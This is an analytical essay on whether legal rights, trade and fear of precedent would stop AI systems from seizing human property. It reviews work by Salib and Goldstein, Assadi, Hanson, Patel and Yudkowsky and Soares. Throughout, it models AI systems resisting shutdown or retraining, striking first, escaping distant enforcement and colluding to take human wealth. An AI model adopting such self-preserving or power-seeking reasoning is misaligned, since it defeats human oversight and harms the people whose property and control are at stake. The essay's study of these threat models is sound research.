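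Ownership of a machine in space has a firmer legal basis than any claim to the land it sits on. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and being in space doesn't change who owns it. But suppose a machine on an asteroid builds a copy of itself from local metal, and the copy builds another. The first machine's owner could argue that they own the copies too, but no country launched those copies, and the treaty was not written with such machines in mind.

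Shareholders in today's AI companies would have no title to the moons, planets or even galaxies that some people expect their shares to turn into one day. Their claim would be against a company, which under present American law could own its machines and whatever they had extracted, but not the planet they were working on. Shareholders could still lose out through new share issues, overpriced contracts or a change in the company's legal home. Even if the company treated them fairly, it could pay them only from what its machines handed over.

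Courts would have some control over machines near Earth, because those machines would depend on Earth for launches, spare parts and probably chips. That control would shrink once the machines could make everything they needed. A remote shut-off works over short distances, but a signal takes about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and a reply takes just as long.

Suppose machines near that star stop obeying the company. The news takes 4.2 years to reach Earth. An enforcement ship that leaves at once and travels at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 42 years to arrive. By then the machines have had more than four decades to prepare, and if their number has doubled every five years, there are more than 500 times as many of them.

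Control of distant resources would therefore depend mostly on the machines that arrived first and on how people designed them before launch. If those machines reliably followed the company's instructions and the law it worked under, a share in the company could still be worth something light years away. The shareholder would also be relying on every later generation of machines to follow the same rules.

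## Trade and legal rights as a reason for AI systems to keep the law

When no enforcer can reach a property, its owner relies on whoever runs it to want to keep the law. Developers may be able to train AI systems to want this. Even if they can't, the systems might leave human property alone because they gain more from trading with humans than from robbing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea in the most detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

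They worry mainly about war between humans and AI systems, not theft. But the winner of such a war would own everything, so a reason for AI systems to keep the peace is also a reason for them to leave property with its current owners.

### A game in which both sides attack

Suppose an AI system's goals overlap with its developer's by 40%, and the developer could build a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The developer would gain by shutting down the first system. The law allows this because the developer owns the system, and the police would help if the system resisted. But the system can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist.

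Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as two players in a game. Each can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AI systems attack by making humans permanently unable to pursue their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
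| AI systems ignore humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI systems in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

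The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gets resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than defending. Limited attacks make little sense because the other side would recover and hit back, so each side wants to strike first and defeat the other permanently. Threatening the AI systems with punishment doesn't help, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

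The game applies only to AI systems of moderate power. Humans can switch off a weak system. A system that could defeat humanity at no risk would not need to bargain, and Salib and Goldstein offer no remedy for that case.

### Why a right not to be switched off is not enough

Some philosophers want the law to protect AI systems from the worst treatment in case they can suffer. If the law forbids humans to delete an AI system but still lets them put it to work for their own ends, then in Salib and Goldstein's model a system that obeys gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone, so the two sides stay at peace.

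That peace depends on the starting payoffs. Let P be the prize for attacking a side that doesn't fight back, and x the amount humans give up under the new law. The AI systems obey only if x is more than 1,000. Humans prefer the arrangement to ignoring the systems only if P − x is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if P is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if the prize is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law can work.

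Even when the payoffs make peace possible, it is an odd peace, because the AI systems would do best by attacking if humans became kinder and left them alone. The systems would also have good reason to doubt that the law would last, since any protection they gain is an equal loss to humans. And if AI systems are growing stronger, humans have a reason to break the promise and attack while they can still win.

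### How small trades change the game

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and agrees to pay 3 for them. If nobody enforces the agreement, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller does best by taking the money without delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever cheats pay damages, both do better by keeping their word.

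Humans and AI systems couldn't use a contract to rule out war, because after a war there might be no court left to hear the case. But a court could enforce a sale in which an AI system supplies a vaccine formula in return for computing time. The system would also need a right to property, or its developer could take the computing time away. And it would need to be able to sue people who damage it, since otherwise they could threaten it into accepting any terms.

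In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade again afterwards. An attack on a peaceful partner brings the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

Mutual attack is still a stable outcome, though, because neither side wants to be trading while the other attacks. As in Basu's game about theft and policing, much depends on what each side expects of the other. Let V be what the AI systems would earn from trade in the long run, and p the probability they give to humans keeping the peace. They do better to trade if

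p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

p has to be more than 50% if V is 6,000, but about 4% is enough if V is 30,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while humans could still make AI systems work without pay. Humans would then be giving up something valuable, which would give the systems more reason to believe them than a promise alone would.

Rights would also give AI systems something to lose, so a court could deter them with fines or a ban from a line of business. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying, because they think these rights would make humans less safe.

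Some evidence from human societies links trade to peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, each side also still needed people to do its work.

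### If humans confiscate AI wealth later

The figure of 1,667 trades doesn't answer the worry that humans will let AI systems get rich and then take their money, because the model gives an attacker the same 5,000 in total however late the attack comes. After 1,600 trades, humans and AI systems have 4,800 each, so in the model humans who attack then gain only 200. In reality, they would keep their own 4,800 and also take whatever survived of the AI systems' 4,800.

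Salib and Goldstein's appendix includes a shorter version with three rounds, in which each honest trade is worth 4 and attacking a peaceful partner leaves the attacker with 10 in total. A player with 8 after two trades does better to trade again and finish with 12. This result depends on the 10 replacing earlier gains. If it were added to the 8, the attacker would finish with 18. Each side would then plan to attack in the last round, and so would have a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

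Even if the prize for attacking is added to earlier earnings from trade, trade can continue as long as nobody knows which round will be the last, and Salib and Goldstein assume that the number of rounds is open-ended. They also ignore that people value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that allowing for this would generally just mean that more trades are needed before trade is worth more than attacking. That holds only if value falls very slowly from one trade to the next. If each trade is worth 0.05% less than the one before, the total value of trade exceeds that of the attack after about 3,600 rounds. With a fall of 0.1% per trade, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the attack is worth.

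AI systems might trade thousands of times a day, in which case little value would be lost between trades. But their growing wealth would still be a problem. If 0.05% of value is lost between trades, all future trade is worth 6,000 to humans at any point. If the AI systems save everything they earn, they have 6,000 after 2,000 trades. From then on, humans would gain by seizing this money, unless doing so was costly.

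Salib and Goldstein reply that governments already have this temptation with foreign companies and immigrants, who often can't vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of having them. This is a fair point about ordinary taxes, but foreign companies can leave, and they often have a home government to complain on their behalf.

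Salib and Goldstein describe a less reassuring precedent in a footnote. The Portuguese Inquisition pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to Portuguese ones, because a debtor's arrest could wipe out the loan. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, but the Inquisition kept the money. The model does not account for this kind of confiscation because it treats humanity as one player, so whoever takes the wealth also bears the loss of trade. A government that needs money this year may seize it and leave later governments to bear that loss.

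Salib and Goldstein also respond to the fear that humans could never take AI rights back. They say that if AI systems did something frightening, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not stop people from acting. Being able to revoke rights makes it safer to grant them early, but it also gives AI systems a reason not to rely on them.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds an argument based on economic growth. Forced labour has usually been bad for whole economies, even when it made the masters rich. The essay cites research finding that the end of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%. It predicts that AI systems will work harder, invent more and choose more valuable jobs if they can keep some of what they earn. Developers could receive a share of those earnings, so they would still have a reason to build the systems. The comparison with serfs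 is uncertain, since today's AI systems work without pay and their effort comes largely from training.

In the essay's scenario, AI systems end up with half of all resources, so humans would be better off only once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If AI rights raised growth from 10% to 12% a year, that would take about 39 years. The Windfall Trust essay proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems own them. AI systems would have to judge whether such a tax was an ordinary part of living under the law or a first step toward confiscating their property.

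### Whether humans will have anything to sell

This argument assumes AI systems want something humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value longer than most people expect. Robots may remain clumsy at delicate work, and some kinds of training data are hard to get. AI systems trained on human writing might even prefer humans for certain jobs, though Salib and Goldstein admit this is speculative.

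Their main argument still applies after AI systems become better than people at everything. They describe a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system might likewise hire a person to maintain its servers because it could use its chips for more valuable work.

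Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. Suppose an AI system needs an hour of chip time to repair a server, and could earn £100 by using that hour for something else. A technician needs a day for the same repair, and needs £60 a day to live on. The system gains by hiring her at any wage below £100. If chips become so plentiful that an hour of chip time is worth only £20, the system will pay her no more than £20 for the day.

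Salib and Goldstein reply with the example of an AI system that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so the system always has a use for another chip. Its demand for chips continues, but their price could still fall. A system that can get an extra hour of chip time for £20 won't pay a person £60 for work that saves it an hour of chip time.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the bargain fails if human labour uses up the resource the AI systems are short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy limits the systems, feeding and heating a technician uses energy the systems could use themselves, and they would do better to seize the power stations. Salib and Goldstein hope that very capable systems would end the shortage by building fusion reactors, leaving chips as the limit.

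Humans also have land, factories and power stations to sell, but they can sell each of them only once. Salib and Goldstein concede that after those sales the argument fails unless human labour is still worth something. An owner could lease her land instead to receive continuing rent, but if the tenant needs nothing from her except permission to use the land, it gains by staying without paying. She then needs an enforcer to collect the rent, and trade was supposed to remove that need. Guive Assadi's argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on human labour.

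### How cheaply one side could win

Even a strong side may prefer a deal to a war if the war would destroy part of what the sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%.

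If the AI systems become stronger, peace may still be better for both sides, but on much worse terms for humans. Suppose the systems have a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of resources. They can expect to get about 93% of resources by fighting, so humans could keep at most about 7% in a peaceful settlement. If humans owned half of all resources at that point, the AI systems could demand most of that half without going to war.

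Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to ensure that war would remain harmful to AI systems. One of their ideas is an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were losing. They think this would hurt AI systems badly and humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing uses other chips. In an AI-run economy, however, advanced chips might also run the farms and hospitals. The threat would then be hard to believe, because carrying it out would badly hurt humans too.

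Rights could also help an AI system grow strong enough to stop needing them. Salib and Goldstein admit that a system of moderate power might trade peacefully, use its wealth to become far more powerful and attack when humans could no longer resist. They would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human supervision or buying weapons or political influence, and might require them to record how they use their computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much power the system could gain from it, because the breach might not have done any harm yet. But someone would still have to detect the breach and be strong enough to impose the penalty.

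The bargain also depends on AI systems having lasting goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the prospect of owning property later might not have influenced them. Developers often replace their models, so the system that signs a contract may no longer be running when payment is due, and its successor may have different goals. Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count AI systems, though they suggest that copies that share goals and can coordinate would act as one.

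### Patel's comparison with pensioners

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case without a formal model, based on the chips, capital and customers that humans start out with. He thinks it naive to rely on making every future AI system love humanity so much that it gives up all its surplus. He argues that Peru, in making a deal with China, would look for terms that made keeping the deal more attractive than breaking it, rather than try to make every Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

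Patel thinks AI systems would put up with taxes and regulation as long as the burden was moderate, much as Americans put up with paying for state pensions. He estimates that Americans who earn more than $100,000 a year give up roughly a fifth of their income to old people. Most pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, rather than out of love for pensioners, but they might well leave if the tax were 99%. Patel also thinks humans should honour their contracts with AI systems and avoid mistreating them, partly because mistreatment could provoke a revolt.

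Sceptics doubt that a superintelligent system would obey laws written by humans. Patel answers that legal institutions have already adapted to great changes. Lawmakers in 1780 did not foresee companies that would employ millions of people around the world, yet the American government still governs Apple. But Apple depends on human staff, who live under that government and can go to prison. Pensioners also have votes, and today's taxpayers will grow old and need pensions themselves, while AI systems won't.

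The advantage that humans start with could also disappear quickly. Suppose AI systems are allowed to own property and begin with 1% as much wealth as humans. If their wealth grows by 30% a year and human wealth by 5%, they catch up in about 22 years. As they get richer, humans have more to gain by confiscating their wealth but less power to do it. The AI systems can foresee this, so the most dangerous time may come while humans could still win.

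### What the law allows in late 2026

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems as property under present law, with neither rights nor duties. A system can hold the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but that gives it control of the coins but not legal ownership.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly so that somebody would be responsible for the damage they caused. The EU didn't adopt the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said AI systems didn't need legal personality. Courts have been no more willing to give AI systems legal status. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to patent inventions that he said his AI system, DABUS, had made. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a machine can't be an inventor, and that owning the machine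 didn't entitle Thaler to the patents. South Africa had granted a patent that listed DABUS as the inventor, but Thaler owned it.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover animals and parts of nature such as lakes, because campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

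Company law may offer a way round these bans, because a company can already own property, make contracts and sue. In 2014 the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a method that uses a limited liability company, a common type of American business whose owners are called members. A person sets up the company as its only member and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides. She then transfers property to the company and resigns. The company now has no owner, but it still owns the property and the AI system directs it. If the company also owned the software and computers that the system ran on, the system would come close to owning itself.

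Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days. Bayern suggested that two companies could avoid this by owning each other, but no court is known to have approved this arrangement for an AI system. The English rule that a company needs a human director is harder to avoid. The Cayman Islands let a foundation company continue without members, but it must have a supervisor.

An AI system could also act through a company whose human owner agreed to follow its advice. As the legal owner, that person could dismiss the system or keep the profits. A company without members would give the system more security, but it would have none of the special duties that Salib and Goldstein want to attach to AI rights. People who traded with such a company might not know that an AI system was in charge.

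## Fear of precedent as protection for owners who produce nothing

Trade gives AI systems no reason to spare people who have nothing left to sell. Those people would live on rent and dividends, as some pensioners do now, and their property would need some other protection from far more capable systems. The precedent argument is that AI systems would spare human property because taking it would make their own less secure.

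### A country to retire to

*Prefer Law to Values*, by Robin Hanson, compares living among robots vastly more capable than people, when humans have few skills to offer, to choosing a country to retire to. Until then, people want robots that make good business partners. A pensioner who moves to Portugal doesn't need the Portuguese to share her values as long as nobody breaks into her flat. Hanson thinks the same would hold among robots, and that in a rich enough world a retirement income would still buy humans a comfortable life.

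Hanson's argument depends on robots keeping the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. They would then maintain courts and police for their own sake, and protecting some human retirees would take little extra effort. If humans had a separate law, robots could stop enforcing it at no risk to themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ greatly, and that the two sides only have to be similar enough to use these methods.

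Hanson said little about why much stronger neighbours would keep one law for everybody. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to him, suggests a reason by treating law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Someone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and anyone he approaches can report him. His recruits also have to consider that they will then belong to a smaller group that has just shown it robs minorities.

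Suppose 100 equally strong agents share a territory. A majority of 51 robs the other 49, then 26 of the 51 rob the remaining 25, and then 14 of the 26 rob the remaining 12. An agent that joins the first majority, and has no better odds than its other members of being among the later winners, has only a 27% chance of still owning anything after the third round. It might well do better to defend the first 49.

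### Assadi's argument step by step

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, applies this reasoning to owners who do no work at all. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska. Alaskan property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other states could amend the constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because of how everybody else would react. People in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose what they earn work and invest less, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

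Alaska is a weak test of whether fear of precedent protects owners. Divided among all other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, and few people would start a war for that even if they didn't fear setting a precedent. Alaskans also work, vote and have relatives in other states. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes a similar point about old and left-handed people. Nobody plots to rob them, but that might be because of sympathy rather than law, and AI systems might have no sympathy.

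In his interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Assadi describes a future with three kinds of AI system. The A systems are the weakest, the B systems are better and the C systems are the best. All three work and own property, while humans own property but produce nothing. His argument runs as follows:

1. The B and C systems could take everything humans own, and would gain from it at first.
2. AI progress continues, so the A systems will one day be unable to do anything useful. They will still own what they have saved.
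3. At that point they will be in the same position as the humans.
4. If the stronger systems have already robbed owners who produce nothing, the A systems can expect the same treatment.
5. The A systems therefore oppose robbing humans now, and the B systems have the same reason to worry about their own later years.

Filan asks about systems so good that nothing will ever replace them. Assadi answers that they might still need the work of weaker systems. Suppose the top systems make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40%. If the top systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay to cover the risk of being robbed too. If the weaker systems earn £40 billion a year and ask for 10% more, the top systems must pay them an extra £4 billion. The top systems would therefore lose money by seizing human property that yields £3 billion.

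Filan points out that the top systems could instead seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves on them. This option, which conquerors of land never had, makes conquest more tempting. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could destroy their own data centre first, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. He also thinks an economy will always have simple, repetitive jobs that small models do more cheaply, so whoever wiped out the small models would have to build more.

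### How large a holding fear could protect

A simple calculation shows how much protection this fear could give. Suppose humans hold a share h of all wealth and AI systems hold the rest. By seizing the human share, the AI systems gain h. The conflict costs them c, measured as a share of all wealth. They also expect to lose a fraction q of the 1 − h they already owned, because their own property is now less secure. Seizure fails to pay when

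h < q × (1 − h) + c

which is the same as

h < (q + c) / (1 + q)

If q is 5% and c is 2%, to use invented figures, the limit is about 6.7%. If humans hold 5% of all wealth, AI systems would gain 5% by taking it and lose 6.75%, so they do better to leave it alone. If humans hold 20%, they would gain 20% by taking it and lose only 6%.

The next table keeps the cost of conflict at 2% and shows how much of their own property AI systems would have to expect to lose before seizure became unprofitable.

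| Human share of wealth | Expected loss needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|
| 1% | None, because the conflict alone costs more than the prize |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 96% |

Fear of precedent therefore protects humans best once they own only a small part of the economy. At the start of the transition, humans own nearly everything, but AI systems are too weak to take it easily. The risk is greatest between these two stages, when AI systems could easily take human property and humans still own a large share of the economy. If humans held half of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 5% a year while AI wealth grew by 30%, their share would take about 12 years to fall below the 6.7% limit.

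The calculation treats AI systems as a single owner, but the A systems have much more to fear than the C systems. If the C systems could carry out the seizure alone and keep the proceeds, the A systems' fears would matter only if they could go on strike or fight. The calculation also leaves out the discounting of future losses. An AI system that expects to become obsolete in 20 years, and values wealth 10% less for each year it has to wait, counts a loss of £1 at that point as a loss of about 12p today.

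Partial seizure is a more serious omission. Suppose humans hold 5% of all wealth and AI systems take a fifth of it, gaining 1% of all wealth. If the seizure costs the AI systems 0.2% of all wealth in conflict and makes them expect to lose 0.5% of their own holdings, their losses total less than 0.7% of all wealth, so they still gain overall. Five such seizures, which could be carried out lawfully as taxes, would leave humans with about a third of what they had.

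### Drawing the line at humans

All of this assumes that AI systems would see an attack on human owners as a threat to themselves. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them too. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and take everything humans own, without any inconsistency. Two AI systems dividing up the world have no need to give most of it to a third party that can't resist much. Yudkowsky and Soares think every AI system would prefer this to the "joint hallucination" that slow, stupid primates own almost everything on Earth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made a similar distinction between themselves and outsiders,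 though nearly all of them were copies of one model.

In the calculation above, a clear line between AI systems and humans reduces q to zero. Only the cost of conflict then protects human property, and the limit falls from 6.7% of all wealth to 2%.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI systems would have to judge one another by past behaviour. People watch how a business partner treats others because they can't see what he intends. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds for intentions, or redesign themselves so that others could. They could also build a new system together that both sides trusted to act for them. Humans couldn't join such an agreement because they couldn't design a trustworthy mind or tell whether someone else's design would cheat them.

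Their other comparison is with a city whose laws make mice the owners of most of its property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. We can safely predict that the mice would end up with little or no power, since nothing would keep the arrangement in place, even though nobody can say when the human residents would take over or what government they would set up.

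The comparison with mice is slightly unfair, because mice can't hold property even when everyone wants them to. A baby who inherits a house is closer to a human retiree among AI systems. She doesn't understand the house and couldn't defend it, yet trustees usually look after it for her until she grows up. But the trustees answer to courts run by people who were once babies themselves and mostly care about babies. Helpless owners can therefore be secure, but their security depends on somebody stronger wanting to protect them.

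*Might law save us from uncaring AI* supports the precedent argument but identifies the same weakness. If one obvious boundary divides the robbers from their victims and no other is as clear, the robbery looks like a special case that won't recur. A clear boundary also makes the robbery easier to organise, because each AI system expects the others to take its side and nobody has to risk recruiting them. The post recommends avoiding separate laws for humans and machines, and favours a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, which would blur the boundary.

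Filan suggests a second boundary, between owners who do some useful work and owners who do none. Under that boundary, the A systems would be safe as long as they had jobs. He also raises with Assadi the argument that, by the logic of precedent, people who expect AI systems to become much more powerful than humans should stop eating pigs to set a good example. People who work on AI risk are probably vegetarian more often than others, but most of them still eat meat. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas AI systems will always know that better ones are coming. He adds that animals don't observe any rule against killing, so humans break no shared rule by killing them. The first answer doesn't explain why people who do think about the connection rarely change what they eat.

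### Why the line might not hold

Assadi denies that greater intelligence makes bargaining problems disappear. Economists have identified two obstacles that can stop even perfectly rational parties from reaching a deal. A party may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing secrets that the other could use against it, and it may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its word once it no longer benefits from doing so. Two AI systems that agreed to rob the humans and split the proceeds equally would face both problems as soon as one grew stronger than the other.

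Inspection might not solve this. Current AI systems are neural networks, huge tables of numbers produced by training, and even the systems themselves can't tell from those numbers what they will do. Assadi also considers a "treaty bot", an AI system that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in it that a weaker party might lack the skill to find. As long as AI systems can't be sure of one another, they will have to judge by past conduct, and a system that has robbed former trading partners looks riskier than one that hasn't.

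The strength of this protection depends largely on how well AI systems can inspect each other. If two systems could confirm with 99% confidence that neither planned to rob the other, they would learn very little more from how each treated human property. Assadi thinks coordination among AI systems will improve but not that far, though nobody has evidence about the systems that would matter.

A second reply concerns how AI systems enter the economy. In people, different mental abilities tend to go together, so someone who can solve very hard mathematical problems can usually also book a flight. AI systems' strengths follow a different pattern. When Assadi wrote, around the start of 2026, the best systems could beat nearly all professional programmers in competitions but struggled with online shopping. He concludes that AI systems won't go suddenly from being too limited to take part in the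 human economy to being too advanced to need it. For a long time they would have to work with people, sign contracts with them and save money under human laws. By the time human labour became worthless, AI systems would have built their fortunes under property law inherited from humans.

If that happened, the world might not divide most naturally between humans and AI systems. An AI system that had worked for a Brazilian firm for 20 years might have more in common with the firm's human shareholders than with a rival firm's AI system. Assadi expects many mixed coalitions, and points out that most possible divisions of the world never lead to war. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would create the dangerous division between them and humans, because they would all share a grievance.

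Assadi also answers the comparison with animals, arguing that people don't trade with ants because they can't make ants understand an offer. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes. He compares humans among AI systems to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's internal systems if he studied them for ten years, but Amazon doesn't rob him. But Amazon doesn't control the police, and the man can call on a state much stronger than Amazon. The example shows that the weak are safe when a third party enforces the law, but not that Amazon would leave him alone if it employed every judge and police officer.

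Filan raises the possibility of a chain reaction. If 200 AI systems each have an independent 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, perhaps through a miscalculation, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The first seizure would damage trust in property, so the other systems would have less to preserve by holding back. Assadi finds this somewhat worrying. He suggests that AI systems might police one another to protect the system as a whole, but human owners would then depend on enforcers again.

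### Where Assadi concedes

The precedent argument applies only if there are many AI systems at different levels of ability. If one system, or a closely coordinated society of them, quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy, it would not need to reassure anyone. Assadi accepts that such a system would have no practical reason not to take everything.

Assadi thinks this is unlikely, and uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth to explain why. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total effort put into software research doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that do AI research speed up their own progress more and more. If it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent years. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data, and a sudden takeoff would be too fast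 for anyone to build many new chips. He therefore puts the chance of a runaway acceleration at 5 to 10%.

The argument also fails if AI systems hate humans, because they would attack even if doing so left them worse off. It fails too if humans wage a campaign of violence against AI systems, because even law-abiding systems would then have a reason to strike back. And it requires AI systems to have lasting goals and own property, since otherwise they have nothing to lose. No country appears to let AI systems own property yet.

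Filan asks why anyone would pay to train an AI system if, under that last condition, it could then keep its own wages. Assadi suggests giving the developer a share of the earnings, and also training the system to want to pay back its costs. He thinks such training would give companies a commercial reason to make systems that share human aims. Filan replies that humans would hardly need the precedent argument if developers could reliably give AI systems whatever aims they liked. Assadi agrees, but expects the aims of AI systems to drift over many generations, and wants property law in place by then.

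Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are his personal estimates, and they don't cover ordinary losses of property. He expects AI systems to eventually own most wealth in either case, and thinks some owners will still lose their property in wars and revolutions.

### War Communism

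Assadi's main evidence that seizing property ruins an economy comes from Russia after the revolution of 1917. Under the policy later known as War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned private trade and took grain from peasants. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the decline the seizures caused.

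Harrison and Markevich (2012) try to separate the causes in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*. Output per head fell by a fifth between 1913 and 1917 and then halved in the next two years, so most of the collapse came after the Bolsheviks took power. Markevich and Harrison (2011) had already found in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* that Russia did somewhat better in the world war than historians had thought, and worse in the civil war.

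The timing of the decline within the civil war also points to the seizures. Output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, and the decline was concentrated in the sectors that the Bolsheviks nationalised early. The economy didn't recover when the fighting stopped. Harrison and Markevich also cite the economic historian Silvana Malle, who compared farming provinces in 1918 and 1919. She found that Bolshevik policy generally lowered productivity, and that combat lowered it further but wasn't decisive.

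There were also other causes. Large-scale industry had grown on army orders during the world war, so it would probably have shrunk anyway when Russia made peace. Germany seized Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. Peasants had little reason to sell grain even before the state took it, because the towns had few goods to offer in return. Bad weather contributed to the famine of 1921, and Harrison and Markevich say it is still hard to tell how much each cause mattered.

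Their evidence supports Assadi's claim that a general attack on property can wreck production, but the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things. Factory owners fled, and peasants sowed less because they expected to lose the surplus. If AI systems robbed only humans who did no work, no factory or farm would lose anyone who ran it. Production would fall only if working AI systems expected to be robbed next, and whether they would expect that is the point in dispute.

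The closest Russian parallel to idle owners is the landed aristocracy, many of whom lived on rent. In 1917 and 1918, peasant communities divided the nobles' estates among themselves, often along with the separate farms of peasants who had left the commune. Within months the state was taking the grain they grew on that land. The peasants became the next victims, as one would expect from the precedent argument, but they hadn't feared this enough to leave the estates alone. The Bolshevik leaders had even less reason to hold back, since they wanted to abolish private property and owned little of it.

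### Conquered peoples

Some writers on AI risk point to conquests in which a people with better technology took everything from a weaker one. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything, and that when they did, it was often a mistake. He isn't a historian, and told AXRP that he is no expert on the American case. Any list of conquests is also biased, because seizures that fear prevented leave no trace in the records. Still, we can ask whether the conquerors in his cases worried about their own property.

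According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee and other Native American nations to take up modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest in a half-forced sale. Andrew Jackson instead drove the Cherokee out. Assadi considers that irrational, because nations further west learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder. But the two presidents differed less than he suggests. Filan points out that even Jefferson's plan would have taken most of the land, and in 1802, under Jefferson, the federal government promised Georgia that it would acquire all Native American land within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms.

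The Cherokee are a difficult case for the view that sharing an economy protects the weaker side. By 1828 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the richest owned slaves, as their white neighbours did. Georgia still gave away their land by lottery. The lottery winners had no reason to fear for their own property, because their titles came from Georgia and would have been worthless if Cherokee titles had stood. Everyone understood that the seizures applied to Native Americans and not to white settlers. Soldiers, taxpayers and settlers elsewhere bore most of the burden of later wars.

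Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which colonists gained by taking everything. When the British arrived in 1803, the sea had cut the island off for about 12,000 years, and its people had very simple tools. By his account, the colonists found no government to negotiate with, and after years of killing on both sides they removed the surviving Tasmanians to a smaller island, where most of them died. He thinks the case of AI systems and humans would be different because they would start with a smaller gap in ability and a shared system of property.

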